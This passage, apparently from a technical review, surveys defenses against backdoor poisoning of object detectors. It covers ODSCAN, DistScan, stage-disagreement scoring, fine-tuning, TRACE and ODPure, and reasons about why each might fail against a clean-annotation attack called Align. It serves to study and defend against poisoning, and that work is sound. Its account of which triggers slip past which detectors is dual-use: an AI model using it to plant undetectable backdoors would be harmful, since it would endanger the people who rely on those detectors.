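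*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which ODSCAN flagged none of 216 backdoored detectors. Some had the global misclassification attack, on which Cheng, Shen and colleagues had reported 95% to 100% accuracy. Wang and colleagues propose a rival method, but their explanation for the failure is plausible. They say ODSCAN assumes a solid-color patch and so can't recover patterns such as a chessboard. Cheng, Shen and colleagues did rebuild a traffic-sign trigger, but only after giving the program the attacker's target class. Align's trigger has several colors, so ODSCAN might miss it too.

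### Comparing the detector's two stages

Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, looks for backdoors in two-stage detectors by measuring how much the two stages disagree. The method subtracts the second stage's score from the first stage's for each proposed region. It then discards small differences and averages the rest. The average was 0.46 to 0.55 for clean versions of four detectors and 0.61 to 0.72 for backdoored versions, so a cutoff of 0.58 separated them.

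However, the backdoored figures come from images that contained the trigger. A developer would need to know the trigger to have such images, and could then directly test whether it makes objects disappear. These tests also used the zero-size attack, which changes boxes.

Align would probably be harder to find this way. Its disappearance attack trains both stages of Faster R-CNN to treat the trigger as background, and its generation attack trains both to treat the trigger as an object. If both stages learn the same false rule, their outputs are unlikely to disagree.

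### Counting predictions before duplicates are removed

Detectors produce many overlapping boxes for each object, then delete the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan, a method by Wang and colleagues, counts the predictions in each class just before this step and compares each class's share with its frequency in the training data. A large difference suggests a backdoor, even if none of the test images contains a trigger.

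DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. If 80% of the training objects are people and 20% are bicycles, but 60% of the predictions are people and 40% are bicycles, the divergence is 0.024 (using natural logarithms). The developer needs the early predictions, the class frequencies and a small set of clean images, but not the detector's weights. DistScan tests YOLOv5 on whole images and Faster R-CNN on crops of single objects, ten per class.

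Across 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, the average accuracy was 97%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the cutoffs that worked best on the models being tested. They also left out backdoors that failed to reduce mAP on triggered images below 5%. Raising the minimum confidence setting from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut the average accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%. In tests with three other attacks from *BadDet* and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, the mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

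DistScan has no published test on a clean-annotation attack, and it would probably miss Align. Label-changing attacks change the class counts in the training labels, and Wang and colleagues found that predictions shift in the same direction. Their misclassification and generation attacks raised the target class's share, while their disappearance attack lowered it. Align leaves all the class counts unchanged. Its generation attack might make the detector miss ordinary hair dryers, but hair dryers are only about 0.02% of COCO's objects, so the change would be too small to notice in whole images.

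### Can retraining remove the backdoor?

Cheng and colleagues tested one defense against Align. They fine-tuned a poisoned detector by training it further on about 21,000 clean images from the PASCAL VOC training set and the COCO validation set. Afterward, the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time and the generation attack nearly 100%.

The additive model predicts this result. The clean images contain no triggers, so nothing in them contradicts what the detector has learned about the trigger. Fine-tuning could still have helped against the generation attack by showing the detector hair dryers without triggers, but PASCAL VOC has no hair-dryer class, and hair dryers are rare in COCO. A fairer test of fine-tuning would use a few hundred clean images of the target class.

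Zhang tried a stronger treatment on the zero-size attack. It randomly reinitializes the stage of the detector that seems most affected, then fine-tunes the whole detector on clean data. The table shows average precision (%) on test images where every object has a trigger and on clean test images.

| Detector | Triggered: before | Triggered: fine-tuned | Triggered: reset | Clean: before | Clean: fine-tuned | Clean: reset |
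|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 | 16.4 | 30.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

Resetting a stage appears to remove the backdoor, while ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of it in place. But after resetting, all four detectors score exactly the same on triggered and clean images, which is suspicious because even a harmless patch on every object should change some results slightly. Resetting also lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 8 points, although the paper claims a loss of less than 4%.

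Resetting one stage and retraining it on clean images might also work better against Align than fine-tuning, because the new stage would not keep the old response to the trigger. But Align trains both stages to respond to the trigger, so resetting only one might not be enough.

A defender who has found the trigger can try to remove the backdoor more directly by training the detector on the examples that Align leaves out. To make them, the defender pastes the trigger onto both objects and background in clean images and keeps the correct boxes. Every triggered person the detector misses then produces a large loss. This should work in principle, but no published test on Align shows how many examples it would take.

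### Testing or cleaning pictures at run time

A developer who can't inspect the training data or fix the detector can still check each incoming picture. TRACE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, runs the detector on several altered versions of a picture and measures how much the detections change. According to Liezenga and colleagues, the method relies on two differences: changing the background affects detections less in a poisoned picture than in a clean one, and adding new objects to the foreground affects them more. Liezenga and colleagues list AUROCs for TRACE of 0.924 on COCO and 0.939 on PASCAL VOC.

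TRACE should work well against Align's generation attack, because a fixed patch that makes the detector report a hair dryer on one background will probably do so on others. Disappearance attacks are harder to detect, since a hidden person has no box whose confidence TRACE could measure. Stop signs could cause false alarms, because detectors also recognize them consistently on different backgrounds.

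*ODPure* tries to remove the trigger's effect so that the detector can still use the picture. It needs only the detector's outputs, with no training data or knowledge of the trigger, and works as follows:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the picture, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths.
2. An image-restoration model repairs each copy. It has learned what natural pictures look like, so it tends to restore real objects better than a damaged trigger.
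3. The detector runs on all 45 copies.
4. A clustering program groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It generally keeps a group only if at least ten boxes agree, and reports the most confident box from each group.

The distance between two boxes is 1 minus their IoU, plus a small term for the distance between their centers. In the street image, the two person boxes 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.6. If the image is 640 pixels wide, their distance is 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.42, which is under the limit of 0.5, so they count as agreeing.

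The table shows attack success rates on COCO in percent, before and after this treatment. All of the attacks changed labels.

| Attack | Detector | Chessboard trigger | Poké Ball trigger | Plain white trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |
| Generation | YOLOv5 | 99.8 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 29.2 | 88.2 → 57.0 |
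| Generation | Faster R-CNN | 95.4 → 0.0 | 97.6 → 12.0 | 92.6 → 51.2 |
| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 94.6 → 1.5 | 95.4 → 31.1 | 95.0 → 62.3 |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 91.9 → 16.3 | 90.9 → 34.9 | 91.1 → 70.9 |

Blur destroys the fine detail in a chessboard, while a white square looks much the same after damage and repair. *ODPure* states in its main text that the method cuts the success of white triggers by more than 60%, but its detailed results show smaller reductions. The repair step is essential, because without it the chessboard disappearance attack on YOLOv5 still succeeded 94.5% of the time.

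*ODPure* works only on the picture and the resulting boxes, so how the attacker trained the detector shouldn't matter. It should weaken Align too, but probably less than it weakens the chessboard attacks. Align's patch is made of smooth blotches of color, which are more likely to survive blurring than a chessboard, and it is opaque, whereas the triggers in these tests were half transparent. A real object such as a T-shirt would be even harder to remove, because the restoration model would treat it as part of the scene.

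Speed is another obstacle. Each picture takes about 15 seconds on a high-end graphics card, which rules out use in a moving car. Checking all of COCO's training images would take about 20 days on one card.

The usual methods for cleaning laser scans remove stray points or thin out dense clusters. Parsons and Li argue that this could also erase distant pedestrians and cyclists, who appear as only a few points. They add that most of these methods were built for single objects with a few thousand points, whereas a driving scene has around 100,000. They did not test any of these methods on Mirage.

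### What a dataset owner can check now

These checks use ordinary tools, but most of them are untested against clean-annotation attacks.

| Check | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each image with a trusted original | Any change to the pixels | Tampering in images that have no trusted original |
| Search for recurring patches and see where they lie relative to boxes | Align's fixed triggers | Faint triggers, varied sizes, real objects |
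| Run an autoencoder and count flagged images by class | Patches that look unnatural, especially in a rare class | Plain or natural-looking triggers |
| Draw the boxes on the resized images | People or objects hidden until resizing | Align, because its boxes are correct at any size |
| Measure accuracy separately for each class on trusted pictures | A class the detector recognizes only with the trigger | Disappearance attacks, and problems in classes with too few test pictures |
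| Paste suspicious patches onto test images | A working backdoor | Any trigger the owner hasn't found |

Comparing the training images with trusted originals is the most reliable check when those originals are available. A company that sends its own photographs to a contractor for annotation can keep the originals and train on those, using only the boxes that come back, so the contractor cannot add a trigger to the training images. Someone who downloads a copy of COCO from a third party can compare it with the official release. Pictures collected from the web usually have no trusted original, and comparison cannot reveal a trigger that was physically present in the photographed scene, because the original contains it too.

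The paste test needs a control, because any patch can hide a small object by covering it. The owner should place the suspicious patch on a few hundred large objects that the detector normally finds, then do the same with an unrelated patch of the same size. If the detector misses 60% of the objects with the suspicious patch and 5% with the unrelated one, covering the objects can't explain the difference. The owner should also try several patch sizes, since Align worked much less well when the trigger's size didn't match the one used in training. Placing the patch on empty background tests whether it makes the detector report objects that aren't there.

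If the test reveals a backdoor, the owner should remove every image that contains the patch and retrain from weights never trained on the poisoned data. Continuing to train the poisoned detector would be fine-tuning, which failed against Align. Repeating the paste test on the new detector would show whether enough poisoned images remained to plant the backdoor again.
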